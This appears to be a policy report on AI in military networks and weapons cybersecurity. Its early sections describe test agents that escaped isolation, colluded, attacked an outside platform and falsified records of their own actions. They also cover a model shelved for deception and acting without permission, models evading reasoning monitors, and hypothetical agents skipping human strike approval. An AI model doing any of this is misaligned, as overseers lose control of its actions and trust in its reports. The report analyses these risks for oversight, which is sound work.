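Staff can reliably detect whether somebody changed a downloaded file on the way by comparing its mathematical fingerprint with the one the developer published. This comparison can't show that the developer's own model is clean, which is a serious concern if the developer is in a rival country or trained the model on the public web.

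A defender can look for a backdoor in the original by searching the training data, examining the model's internal workings or trying to provoke the bad behaviour. Souly and colleagues note that the defender has the advantage of inspecting both the data and the model after the attacker has chosen the poisoned documents. But developers of open-weight models often release the weights without the training data, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger would have to guess it. Ordinary testing is therefore weak protection against a backdoor, much weaker than against prompt injection.

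An army can better protect itself by giving important documents to two models from different developers and having a person review any differences between their outputs. An attacker would then have to corrupt both models in the same way, which is harder but still possible if both learned from the same web pages.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Design mistakes made some of the exercises impossible. Many agents given those exercises looked for ways to fool the scoring software, and this grew into an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that runs a platform for sharing AI models.

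According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents also falsified small parts of the record of their own actions.

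The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts to study, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data was also missing a small part of the activity. The exact numbers are therefore uncertain, but the main events are not in doubt.

Other developers' models have done similar things on a smaller scale. Anthropic and Meta have reported agents leaving their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, including attempts to create fake online identities.

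OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the attack to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring. The new controls helped but didn't prevent another escape. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to work offline got around its network limits and reached a public chatbot, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Monitoring software raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

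### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Eight days after that escape, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. Mint adds that it sometimes continued projects without asking permission, or used outside tools when this was unsafe.

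OpenAI had also made the model less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and safety, which an army would also face. A headquarters wants an agent that keeps working when a radio link fails or a database rejects its first query, but the same persistence is dangerous if the obstacle is a rule.

The decision is mildly reassuring because the developer found the problem in its own tests and gave up a planned release. But military customers can't count on every supplier to apply the same standard, or to keep to it when a competitor releases a stronger model.

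### The same behaviour inside a military network

In war, agents would often find their tasks blocked. Suppose a commander tells an agent to find the launcher in the valley by dawn, but the best video belongs to an ally who has not granted access. If the agent found another user's password and used it to open the video, it might locate the launcher but cause a serious dispute with the ally. An agent ordered to disable one air-defence network might reach it through a hospital's computers. At the fourth degree of access, where a person approves each attack, the most dangerous shortcut would be to call a function that sends the order without waiting for approval. The agent would then have moved itself to the fifth degree without anyone having decided to allow it.

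Falsified records would make these failures harder to discover. To find out why a weapon fired, an investigator needs a log that the agent could not edit.

None of this has been shown to happen on a military network, and the July incident is limited evidence that it would. In that incident, models with strong hacking skills were running hacking exercises, with thousands of agents active at once and some impossible tasks. A chatbot that summarises maintenance manuals on GenAI.mil has neither the tools nor much incentive to do anything similar. The incident is much closer to the work of Army Cyber Command, which is applying agents to network attacks.

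The next table shows that recent models do better in developers' tests. The first four rows come from OpenAI's system card. The last comes from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) and covers more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment). Most of those scenarios could only be solved by escaping the sandbox.

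| What the test counted | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Working around a warning or access barrier | GPT-5.6 Sol, 64% | GPT-6 Astra, 19% |
| Attacking off-limits systems during very hard hacking exercises | GPT-5.6 Sol, 55.4% | GPT-6 Astra, 0% |
| Unintended outcomes in simulated office work | GPT-5.6 Sol, 18.8% | GPT-6 Astra, 3.4% |
| The same, with instructions on when to ask the user first | GPT-5.6 Sol, 8.0% | GPT-6 Astra, 3.0% |
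| Using passwords or files outside the sandbox | Claude Mythos 5, 39% | Claude Mythos 5.2, 3.1% |

The improvement is large but depends on the test. GPT-6 Astra never attacked the off-limits systems, but it worked around about one in five barriers in simulated offices, where the stakes were mostly low. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out simulated supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that the victim relies on) without authorisation. OpenAI warns that a score of zero does not mean the model would respect every limit elsewhere.

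Some of the improvement may also come from models recognising that they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Misbehaviour can also be far rarer in ordinary work than in tests designed to tempt a model. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safeguards, or starting other agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01 percent of the completions it monitored inside the company. At that rate, a military system producing a million completions a day would have up to 100 such cases daily, most of them probably trivial.

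In the office tests, instructions reduced unintended outcomes but did not eliminate them. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol when to ask for confirmation cut its rate by more than half, but GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 percent. For anything connected to a weapon, the limit has to be enforced outside the model. The weapon's own software could refuse any order that lacks a code from an officer's separate device, however persuasive the agent's request. This safeguard could still fail if the software is flawed, as OpenAI had also wrongly believed that its agents were isolated.

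Monitoring is a useful second barrier if someone can act on the alarm quickly. The two and a half hours that OpenAI took in September would be far too long for an agent with access to a drone. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning may also be becoming less effective. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade monitors when testers instruct it to.

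### Adversarial testing and the Pentagon

In adversarial testing, a team attacks a system as an enemy would, before a real enemy can. The team hides instructions in documents, plants false records and gives agents tasks they cannot complete without breaking a rule. The results apply only to the system tested, including its tools, permissions and safeguards, as the gap between Opus 4.6's coding and graphical-interface results shows.

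Testing is also better at finding faults than at proving their absence. If a team makes *n* independent attacks on a model and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. To show that fewer than one attack in 10,000 succeeds, the team would need about 30,000 attacks without a success, and would have to start again after a significant change to the model. The calculation assumes that the enemy's attacks resemble the team's, but a capable enemy will try different ones.

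The Pentagon has said more publicly about who should make models safe than about how its own models perform under attack. In Stassis (2026), *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, Emil Michael says that companies must be "careful and thoughtful" about their models' potential as weapons. He was referring to the use of models such as Mythos as cyber weapons, which is a different danger from an enemy misleading a model that the Pentagon uses. ChatGPT went through months of security testing before it was added to GenAI.mil, but the length of the testing does not show what the testers tried or how often they succeeded.

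Suppliers can't do all of this testing for the department. OpenAI can measure how often its model obeys a hidden instruction in an email, but it may never see the secret documents, the targeting tools or the permissions that a headquarters gives the model. The department knows its own network but may not know how the supplier trained the model. The confusion over who was checking Maven's data before the Minab strike could easily recur with this testing. Hegseth's instruction to treat obstacles in testing as "operational risks" makes that more likely, because adversarial testing is slow and is meant to find reasons for delay.

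The department has good reason to keep secret how successful attacks were done, since an enemy could repeat them. It could still publish how many attacks its testers made on each kind of system and how many succeeded, much as Anthropic and OpenAI do for their commercial models.

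## How secure weapons and battlefield software are against attack

If an army relies on a weapon's own software to refuse an AI agent's unauthorised orders, an attacker who controls that software can make it accept them. Attackers could also alter the logs that investigators need, or the list of places that forces may not strike. American auditors and testers have published findings on the security of such software since long before language models arrived. Most of those findings show weak security, although secrecy rules usually hide which weapons they concern.

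### A weapon as a networked computer

Software runs nearly every function of a modern weapon, from aiming a missile to supplying a pilot with oxygen. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) explains that such weapons are hard to protect because they exchange data with headquarters, maintenance systems and other weapons, sometimes over networks that also carry logistics and personnel records. An attacker who gets into a weakly protected system may be able to move to a better protected one. Keeping a weapon off the internet helps, but data still reaches it on discs and USB sticks, and through its radio and radar receivers.

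Weapons also stay in service far longer than office computers. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the Air Force plans to fly the B-52 bomber, a 1950s design, through the 2050s, and is fitting it with new engines, cockpit displays and radar. Each upgrade puts new software beside old equipment, some of which has almost no protection of its own. Ships, for example, use industrial control systems to run engines and put out fires, and manufacturers designed many of these systems for places where everyone with access could be trusted. Pentagon officials told GAO in 2018 that programme offices might not know which of these systems their weapons contained.

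Fixing a known weakness is slow. One programme had 21 days to install each security update, but fully testing an update could take months. Thorough testing is reasonable, because a faulty update to an aircraft's software could be catastrophic. Some weapons can receive updates only at particular bases. Until they are updated, they operate with weaknesses that the software's maker may already have announced publicly.

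Many of these problems began at the design stage. Until about 2014, the Pentagon concentrated on protecting its networks and office systems, and many weapon programmes started without any high-level cybersecurity requirement. GAO concluded that the department probably has an entire generation of weapons whose designers paid too little attention to cybersecurity. Adding protection to a finished weapon is harder and more expensive than including it in the original design.

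### One hour to get in, one day to take control

A 2018 GAO review found that nearly all the major weapons programmes that went through operational testing between 2012 and 2017 had cyber weaknesses serious enough to endanger a mission. GAO read reports on weapons that military teams had tested in those years, mostly late in development, and interviewed nine programme offices.

A two-person test team got into one weapon system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Other teams watched operators' screens in real time, or copied, changed and deleted data. One team made a message appear on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. The testers mostly used basic to moderately sophisticated tools, some of them free on the internet. Some weapons were better protected, including one that kept out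 remote users but not people with physical access.

Operators often failed to notice the test attacks. One test team worked undetected for several weeks. When testers rebooted a system to imitate an attack, its operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. Another system detected the intruders, but its warning indicator was always red, so operators had learned to ignore it. Commanders also reportedly disregarded software alerts before the Minab strike. An alarm for monitoring an AI agent would be equally useless if it went off constantly.

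Many programme officials nevertheless told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems nobody had tested. They pointed to the security controls they had installed. But one system that restricted what each user could do also sent passwords unencrypted between its parts, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password. Another programme office had fixed only one of 20 weaknesses found in an earlier assessment, and the next testers used weaknesses from that assessment to take control of the system. Officials there said the weaknesses had not been fixed because of a contractor's error.

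Some officials called the tests unrealistic because testers received design information that an enemy would not have. An enemy might well need more than a day to take control. But most tests lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours, whereas a determined enemy could take years. Testers were also not allowed to attack some connected networks. A Pentagon test official gave a better reason for caution about the nine-second password, saying that such times mean little when an attacker has months. The tests probably missed more weaknesses than they exaggerated, though developers may have fixed some of the weaknesses that testers found before the weapons entered service.

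### Contracts and late tests

By 2021 the department had made progress. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) looked at a radar, an anti-jamming system, a ship, a ground vehicle and a missile. All five programmes had tested their cybersecurity during development or planned to, and one had changed its design because of the results. The five programmes also had better access to specialists than programmes had reported in 2018.

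Their contracts were much weaker, and three of the five contained no cybersecurity requirements when the department signed them. One contract specified how much vibration the system had to withstand on jet and propeller aircraft, and another prohibited sharp edges that could injure people, but neither included detailed cybersecurity requirements. Contractors told GAO that requests for proposals often required only that a system "be cyber resilient". The government can reject a vehicle that reaches 55 miles an hour when the contract requires 60, but it can't measure resilience in a comparable way unless the contract defines it. The department signed these contracts in 2015 and 2016, before the armed services issued detailed guidance, so newer ones may be better.

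GAO recommended that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps give their programmes guidance on writing cybersecurity into contracts. The Army did so in March 2022. GAO still lists its recommendations to the Navy and Marine Corps as open. In May 2026, Navy officials said they expected to finish the guidance by the end of fiscal year 2028, more than seven years after GAO asked for it.

Testing has not kept improving either. GAO's 2026 assessment found that fewer major programmes had completed cyber assessments before important milestones than a year earlier. On the Pentagon's faster route, which gives programmes five years to build or field a prototype, only four of 19 programmes had completed the recommended assessments, or planned to, before moving to another route. The year before, it was three of 12. These numbers are too small to show a decline, but in both years about three-quarters of the programmes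 had neither completed the assessments nor planned to before moving.

Officials in both B-52 upgrade programmes plan to hold two important cyber tests after production starts, although the guidance recommended holding them during development. They say the upgrades are urgent, and the equipment being replaced is old. But if the tests reveal a serious weakness, the Air Force may have to correct it in aircraft it has already modified.

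The rules for cyber testing are stricter than the practice. *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*, from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, states that all Department of War systems must undergo cyber testing during development, including prototypes that may later join its networks.

GAO also asked programmes about zero trust, a set of principles under which a system verifies every access attempt, even from inside its own network. These checks would be particularly useful against an AI agent that already has an account on the network. More programmes are adopting zero trust than in 2025, but most are not. Some replied that they had started before the requirement existed, or that their weapon had no network connection. The Pentagon wants all its IT organisations to adopt the principles by 2027, but it had not yet written separate guidance for weapons when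 GAO reported.

### Half the systems passed

The Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently judges whether weapons work under combat conditions. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) assessed 12 systems for survivability, which includes resistance to cyberattack as well as to physical and electronic threats. Six passed. Two passed in part and four failed, mainly because they were vulnerable to cyberattack.

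Over the previous nine years, 40 of 132 systems had passed, or 30 percent. The rise to 50 percent is weak evidence of improvement because it is based on only 12 systems, and the systems differ from year to year. If the true pass rate were still 30 percent, six or more of 12 systems would pass by chance about one time in eight.

The report's most relevant case for language models is the Air Force's air operations centres, where staff plan and direct air campaigns. The centres run an older set of programs, and the Air Force is adding a newer set, called Block 20, in stages. In February 2025, testers searched the older programs at one centre for cyber weaknesses, and DOT&E classified the results. Block 20 was also installed there, but operational constraints, administrators' decisions and poor support from the programme office kept the testers from collecting usable data on it.

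DOT&E had recommended a cyber assessment of the Block 20 supply chain in three consecutive annual reports. This supply chain consists of the places and tools developers use to write and deliver the software. The Air Force did not do the assessment in fiscal year 2025, while new pieces of Block 20 kept reaching the centres. As a result, nobody outside the programme can say whether this software is better or worse protected than what it replaces.

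DOT&E similarly has too little data to judge whether Cyber Command's main collection of tools would keep working under enemy attack. The command is applying AI agents to network attacks.

### The 2025 cut to the test office

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink from 94 people to 46 and to stop using contractors for support. He cited an internal review that found redundant and non-essential work there, and argued that this work slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

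The argument about redundancy has some merit, since each armed service has its own test organisation and DOT&E mainly approves their plans and evaluates the results. But a service that has spent years on a weapon has an interest in declaring it ready, which is why an independent office exists. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, objected that so few people might be unable to oversee critical programmes.

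GAO examined the effects from January to June 2026 and found that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). It named programmes on the faster route, which often miss their cyber assessments, as one of the affected areas. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes the danger that new weapons will reach troops before the office can catch their problems.

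The office also removed 90 programmes from its oversight list, according to Breaking Defense. The staff cut does not explain all of these removals. GAO found several factors behind them, and DOT&E dropped one hypersonic missile because its prototype programme had ended. DOT&E counted 173 systems on its list on 30 September 2025, but Breaking Defense gives that figure for May, so it is unclear whether the 173 include the 90. Even with 173 systems on the list, there are almost four for each of the 46 people. The effect on cybersecurity will be hard to measure because reports will not include weaknesses that nobody looked for.

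### The Army's new command network

The Army intends its Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2) to replace separate battlefield networks with one platform that shares data among soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril leads a team of companies, including Palantir and Microsoft, that is building a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division. In an internal memo in September 2025, the Army's chief technology officer rated the risk of an early version as "very high" because an enemy was likely to be able to gain lasting, undetected access. Reuters and other news organisations reported the memo the next month.

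One of the three problems that led to that rating was that any authorised user could open all the applications and data, whatever their clearance or job. A clerk's stolen password could therefore have been as useful to an enemy as a general's. Another was that the platform kept no log of what users did, so the Army could not have traced a leak or found out who had changed a record.

The third problem was that the platform ran applications from other suppliers that had not gone through the Army's security checks. One had 25 serious weaknesses in its code, and three others each had more than 200 possible weaknesses. Some of these may have been harmless, but they still needed assessment.

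The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, replied that the memo was part of a process for finding weaknesses, ranking them and reducing the risk. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot of the programme. Palantir said the Army had found no weaknesses in Palantir's platform. That could be true even if the system as a whole had all three problems. Army officials said in October that they had mitigated the critical deficiencies.

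If so, the Army took only weeks to deal with the kind of problem that some programmes in GAO's 2018 review had left in place from one assessment to the next. Assessments are meant to find faults early, and developers can change a prototype much more easily than a finished weapon. But the claim that the problems are under control comes from the Army itself, and DOT&E's annual report, published five months later, has no chapter on NGC2 among its Army programmes. The companies had also followed the old habit of adding security late, building a platform for sharing battlefield data before they could control who saw it.

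### What a language model adds

None of the memo's reported findings concerned a language model. Connecting one to a platform like this would make all three problems worse, because a model needs data from many places, may act for many people and changes often.

An agent that answers questions about a battle has to read from many systems. Connecting it to ten previously unlinked systems takes ten connections, but creates a possible route through the agent between any two of them, which makes 45 pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2). The 179 sources that Central Command had connected to Maven in 2024 form 15,931 pairs. Most of these pairs are not usable routes, because a source such as a satellite feed may send data without accepting any. Maven also had many of its connections before it had a language model. One-way connections are a good safeguard for a model that only reads, but they are not enough once an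 agent can redirect a drone or edit a target list.

A supply clerk and an intelligence analyst normally see different files, but an agent that serves both needs access to everything either is allowed to see. If the agent uses its own permissions to answer every request, the clerk can learn secrets by asking for them, much as any user of the early NGC2 prototype could open everything. Instructing the model to keep secrets is weak protection because prompt injection can override the instruction.

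The surrounding software is safer if it limits each of the agent's requests to what the person asking is allowed to see, and logs both the person and the agent. This works less well for an agent that watches for launchers all night, because nobody is making each request and the agent needs standing permissions. The logs may also go unread, since an agent can make thousands of requests a day. In several of the tests that GAO reviewed, the logs had recorded the intruders but nobody had read them.

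Frequent software changes make test results go out of date. In GAO's 2026 assessment, 51 weapon programmes reported using modern software methods, most of which deliver small updates often. Language models change quickly too, and the Pentagon moved Maven from Claude to other models within months. If a full cyber test takes three months and the model or its tools change every two, each version is replaced before its test is finished. Staff could run a fixed set of automatic checks after every change and repeat the full test whenever an agent gains a new connection or permission. The automatic checks would find only the kinds of weakness their designers had anticipated.

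Frequent updates can also improve security by closing a known weakness in days. Language models may help to defend weapons too. An agent that read every log might have caught some of the testers whom operators missed, but it would need access to all those logs, so an attacker would gain a great deal by taking it over.

The added danger depends mostly on which systems the model can access. If an agent can request a strike through Maven, an attacker who takes over its account may be able to request one too. Testers would have to attack a weapon with the agent connected, because adding the agent might make the weapon fail a cyber test it had previously passed.

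## How secure defence networks, suppliers and staff are

A language model that works on military files can be no safer than the network that stores them. Since 2024, intruders have reached the US nuclear weapons agency, a state's Army National Guard, the Pentagon's personnel records and an Air Force cloud platform. In two cases they had access for about nine months. The published cases are a biased sample, because governments often have to disclose a breach but seldom describe an attack that failed, and most of what happens on classified networks stays secret. They are good evidence of how intruders get in and how long they can stay, but nobody outside government can use them to work out what share of attacks succeed.

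### SharePoint and the National Guard

In July 2025, attackers exploited flaws in Microsoft SharePoint, a program for storing and sharing documents, before Microsoft had fixed them. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, was one of at least 100 victims. Microsoft said three Chinese groups had been using the flaws since at least 7 July, according to *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says* (Salem, 2025).

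Hackers attacked the agency's Kansas City plant, which makes parts for nuclear weapons, on 18 July. ExecutiveBiz's *Foreign Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws to Breach US Nuclear Weapons Plant* notes that Microsoft released a fix for the SharePoint flaws on 19 July. Even installing it immediately would have been too late, so only other barriers inside the network could have limited the damage.

The known damage is small. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) cites a source who knew of no sensitive or classified information that the attackers had obtained. Cyber Daily's *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft SharePoint exploitation* (2025) quotes an Energy Department spokesman who said the department had suffered little because it mostly used Microsoft's cloud service. This is plausible because the flaws affected servers that customers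 ran themselves. But both statements date from the first week, when investigators had probably not finished their work.

The intrusion into the National Guard was more serious. A Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon "extensively compromised" one state's Army National Guard network between March and December 2024, according to a Homeland Security memo quoted in Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hacks into National Guard systems a 'serious escalation,' experts warn* (2025). The group took administrators' login details, network diagrams, a map of locations across the state and soldiers' personal information. It also collected the network's traffic with Guard networks in every other state, including login details for those networks.

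One successful intrusion therefore gave the group a way to attempt many more. Salt Typhoon had already used stolen configuration files to break in elsewhere, according to the memo quoted by MeriTalk. In about 14 states, Guard units also belong to the centres that share intelligence about threats, including cyberattacks, with local authorities. Homeland Security sent the Guard and the states advice on detecting and limiting such intrusions, but that advice protects a state only if it also replaces the stolen login details.

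### Two breaches discovered in 2026

Intruders had access to the Pentagon's main personnel database from October 2025 to July 2026. UNN's *Hackers gained access to the data of nearly 3 million people*, which relays ABC News, reports that the breach exposed the Social Security numbers and job details of 2.76 million living people and 294,000 who had died. DiMolfetta's *Pentagon personnel breach — undetected for months — renews cyber standard scrutiny* (2026) reports that the department took roughly nine months to notice.

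The Pentagon fixed the flaw, offered credit monitoring and said it had no evidence of misuse. Credit monitoring helps against thieves who open bank accounts in other people's names. A foreign intelligence service would more likely use the records to learn who does which job and choose whom to deceive or recruit, and this would leave few traces for the Pentagon to find.

In November, Reuters' *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (Stone and Satter, 2026) reported a breach that could endanger tactical, personnel and logistics data. According to TechRadar's *US Air Force cloud computing platform reportedly hacked in worrying cyberattack*, the attackers used a software flaw to reach the control plane, from which administrators manage the rest of the platform. It is unclear whether they took anything.

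Anonymous sources disagree about how much the breach matters. One told Reuters it was "a big deal". Another, in Republic World's *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System*, called it a minor nuisance that affected no classified or mission-critical system. Both could be right if the intruders gained control of the platform but did little with it. The second source also dated the intrusion to early 2026, but the Air Force discovered it only in the autumn, while preparing an upgrade. The intruders may therefore have had access for most of the year.

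Because of the clean-up, the Air Force also had to pause planned repairs to other serious flaws in some of the platform's applications, which left those flaws open for longer.

In 2023, Cloud One's leaders claimed a "100% success rate" against about 10 million attempted intrusions a year, according to IBTimes UK's *US Air Force's Cloud One Reportedly Hacked*. That figure can include only the attempts that someone noticed.

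### Suppliers and their certificates

A supplier can give outsiders access to defence systems without a break-in. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported in July 2025 that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems. The engineers could not enter commands themselves, so they sent them to "digital escorts" in the United States, who had security clearances but often lacked the skill to recognise a harmful command. Some of these systems held data at Impact Level 5, the security level at which GenAI.mil now runs.

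Microsoft stopped using the engineers for this work within days, and Hegseth later ordered an outside audit. ProPublica did not report that any engineer had abused the arrangement. But for years the safeguard had depended on a person approving work they could not judge. An officer who approves an AI agent's computer commands could easily end up in the same position.

Smaller contractors hold drawings, parts lists and repair manuals that would help an enemy, and for a long time the department let them vouch for their own security. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) began appearing in contracts in November 2025. Under its middle level, companies that handle sensitive unclassified information must meet 110 security requirements, and most will eventually need an outside assessor to confirm that they do. The department planned to make outside assessments a common contract condition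 from November 2026.

When it wrote the rules, the department estimated that about 76,600 companies would need one of these assessments. A certificate lasts three years, so assessors would have to complete about 490 a week to keep them all certified. Small firms may leave defence work rather than pay for an assessment. The scheme should still reduce the theft of drawings, but it would not have prevented the SharePoint attacks, because it covers how a contractor protects information on its own network, not whether the software it sells has flaws.

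### People who go around the secure system

In March 2025, Hegseth discussed planned strikes in Yemen on Signal, a commercial messaging app, in a group chat to which the national security adviser had accidentally added a journalist. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in December 2025 that Hegseth had used his personal phone to send the number and timing of American aircraft over hostile territory two to four hours before the strikes. The inspector general concluded that he had broken department policy on personal devices and unapproved apps, and that the disclosure could have put pilots at risk. Hegseth had the authority to decide what was classified, and the inspector general did not find that he had misused it. *Pete Hegseth Faces Another Pentagon Security Crisis* (2026), from the celebrity-news site RadarOnline, summarises the findings.

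Signal encrypts messages well, but encryption doesn't help when a group member adds the wrong person. Staff can also expose information through chatbots. An official who finds a paid commercial chatbot much faster than the government's version has a strong reason to paste a document into it. A ban on commercial chatbots is more likely to work if the approved tool is nearly as good, which is one of the better security arguments for GenAI.mil.

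### Britain's payroll and the Afghan spreadsheet

In May 2024, British Defence Secretary Grant Shapps told Parliament that an attacker had entered a payroll system holding the names and bank details of about 270,000 current and former members of the armed forces. A contractor ran the system, which was separate from the Ministry of Defence's main network. Shapps said failings by the contractor might have made the attack easier, and he could not rule out that a foreign state was involved. The ministry took the system offline and ordered a review of the contractor's work.

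The more dangerous leak was caused by an official's mistake rather than a hacker. In February 2022, a defence official emailed a spreadsheet outside the government, believing it held details of about 150 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. It actually held details of about 18,700 applicants, many of whom feared Taliban reprisals for having worked with British forces. The ministry learned of the leak in August 2023, when part of the data appeared on Facebook. It then obtained a court order that kept the leak secret until July 2025, and brought thousands of people to Britain through an unannounced route.

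A government-commissioned review later concluded that the Taliban were unlikely to target somebody solely for appearing in the spreadsheet. Even so, a better system would have let the official share 150 records without access to the rest. Members of Parliament criticised the ministry for relying on spreadsheets to handle such sensitive cases.

Old technology is a problem across the British government. In January 2025 the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, reported significant gaps in the cyber defences of 58 critical systems that independent assessors had examined. Departments were running at least 228 outdated systems and didn't know how vulnerable they were. These figures cover the whole government, so they are only indirect evidence about defence.

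### Zero trust by September 2027

Older networks often check users when they enter and then let them move freely. Under zero trust, software checks the person, the device and the permission for every request, including requests from inside the network. An intruder with an administrator's stolen password would then also need an approved device, and could open only what that administrator's job requires. This would have made the passwords Salt Typhoon stole much less useful.

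The Pentagon's 2022 strategy divides the work into 152 activities. Pentagon organisations are supposed to complete 91 of them, the "target level", by the end of September 2027. Pentagon testers found in 2024 that Flank Speed, the Navy's cloud service for office work, had met 151, so the goal is achievable for a modern office system. Weapon programmes are much further behind. The National CIO Review's *U.S. Nuclear Supply Chain Exposed in Cyberattack on Key Facility* describes protections for industrial equipment as still in development, which leaves plants such as the one in Kansas City exposed.

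With less than ten months left, the department could well meet the deadline for many office networks but miss it for its older equipment. Counting completed activities can also hide the most important gaps. A base that had finished 90 of the 91 would look nearly safe even if the missing one was the check on its administrators. Zero trust only establishes that a request is permitted, so if hidden text in a document causes an AI agent to send a permitted request, that request will pass every check.

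### Replacing the encryption

Encryption can protect data after an intruder has stolen it, but a large quantum computer could break much of the encryption in use. Post-quantum cryptography is designed to resist such computers. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which sets the encryption rules for the most sensitive US networks, urged the owners of those networks to speed up the switch to it. The networks include military command and weapons systems, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

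AI is one reason for the hurry. The NSA said that discoveries by AI companies affect the encryption that businesses and agencies now use, though officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Several unnamed AI companies had already given the government the details. In separate research published on 30 November, Anthropic described a quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. Cryptographers quoted in The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* consider that attack far from practical and advise organisations to keep moving to the new standards. They also recommend systems whose algorithms are easy to replace, which seems wise if AI keeps finding weaknesses at this rate.

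From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. An executive order also moved the deadline for completing the federal government's switch to these algorithms from 2035 to 2030. Meeting these deadlines won't protect data that an enemy has already copied. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted files now to read later, CBS News reports in *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. For example, if an enemy copied a file in 2026 containing an informant's name that must stay secret for 30 more years, the file's original encryption has to hold until 2056.

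Weapons are harder to change than office software. Many devices check a digital signature before they accept new firmware, the built-in software that starts them up. An attacker who could forge the signature could make a missile's computer accept hostile software as a genuine update. Manufacturers sometimes fix the signature check in the hardware, so the NSA wants buyers to prioritise this check before purchase. It recommends isolating and monitoring systems that cannot be repaired immediately, which is practical for an archive but much less so for a radio needed to communicate with aircraft.

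### Fifteen hours and $168

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. It expected every model released in 2026 to fail to take control of the network. On 1 December it announced that two OpenAI models had done so without human help. These details come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

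| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Each model began with a connection to the network but no password. It had to obtain an encoded form of the main administrator's password in the company's research section, which had its own user accounts and controls. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI reported that in April the best model completed the institute's much easier test network in only 3 of 10 attempts.

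The test conditions made the models' task easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and no security team was watching the network. The software lacked recent security updates, and one Windows protection for stored passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The result is therefore strong evidence that a model can take over a network once inside, but only weak evidence that it can get in.

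Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the test does not show a model could evade a capable security team. That is fair, but the breaches above suggest that defenders are often slow. Intruders had access to the Pentagon's personnel records for nine months, more than 400 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. Haigh also warned that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

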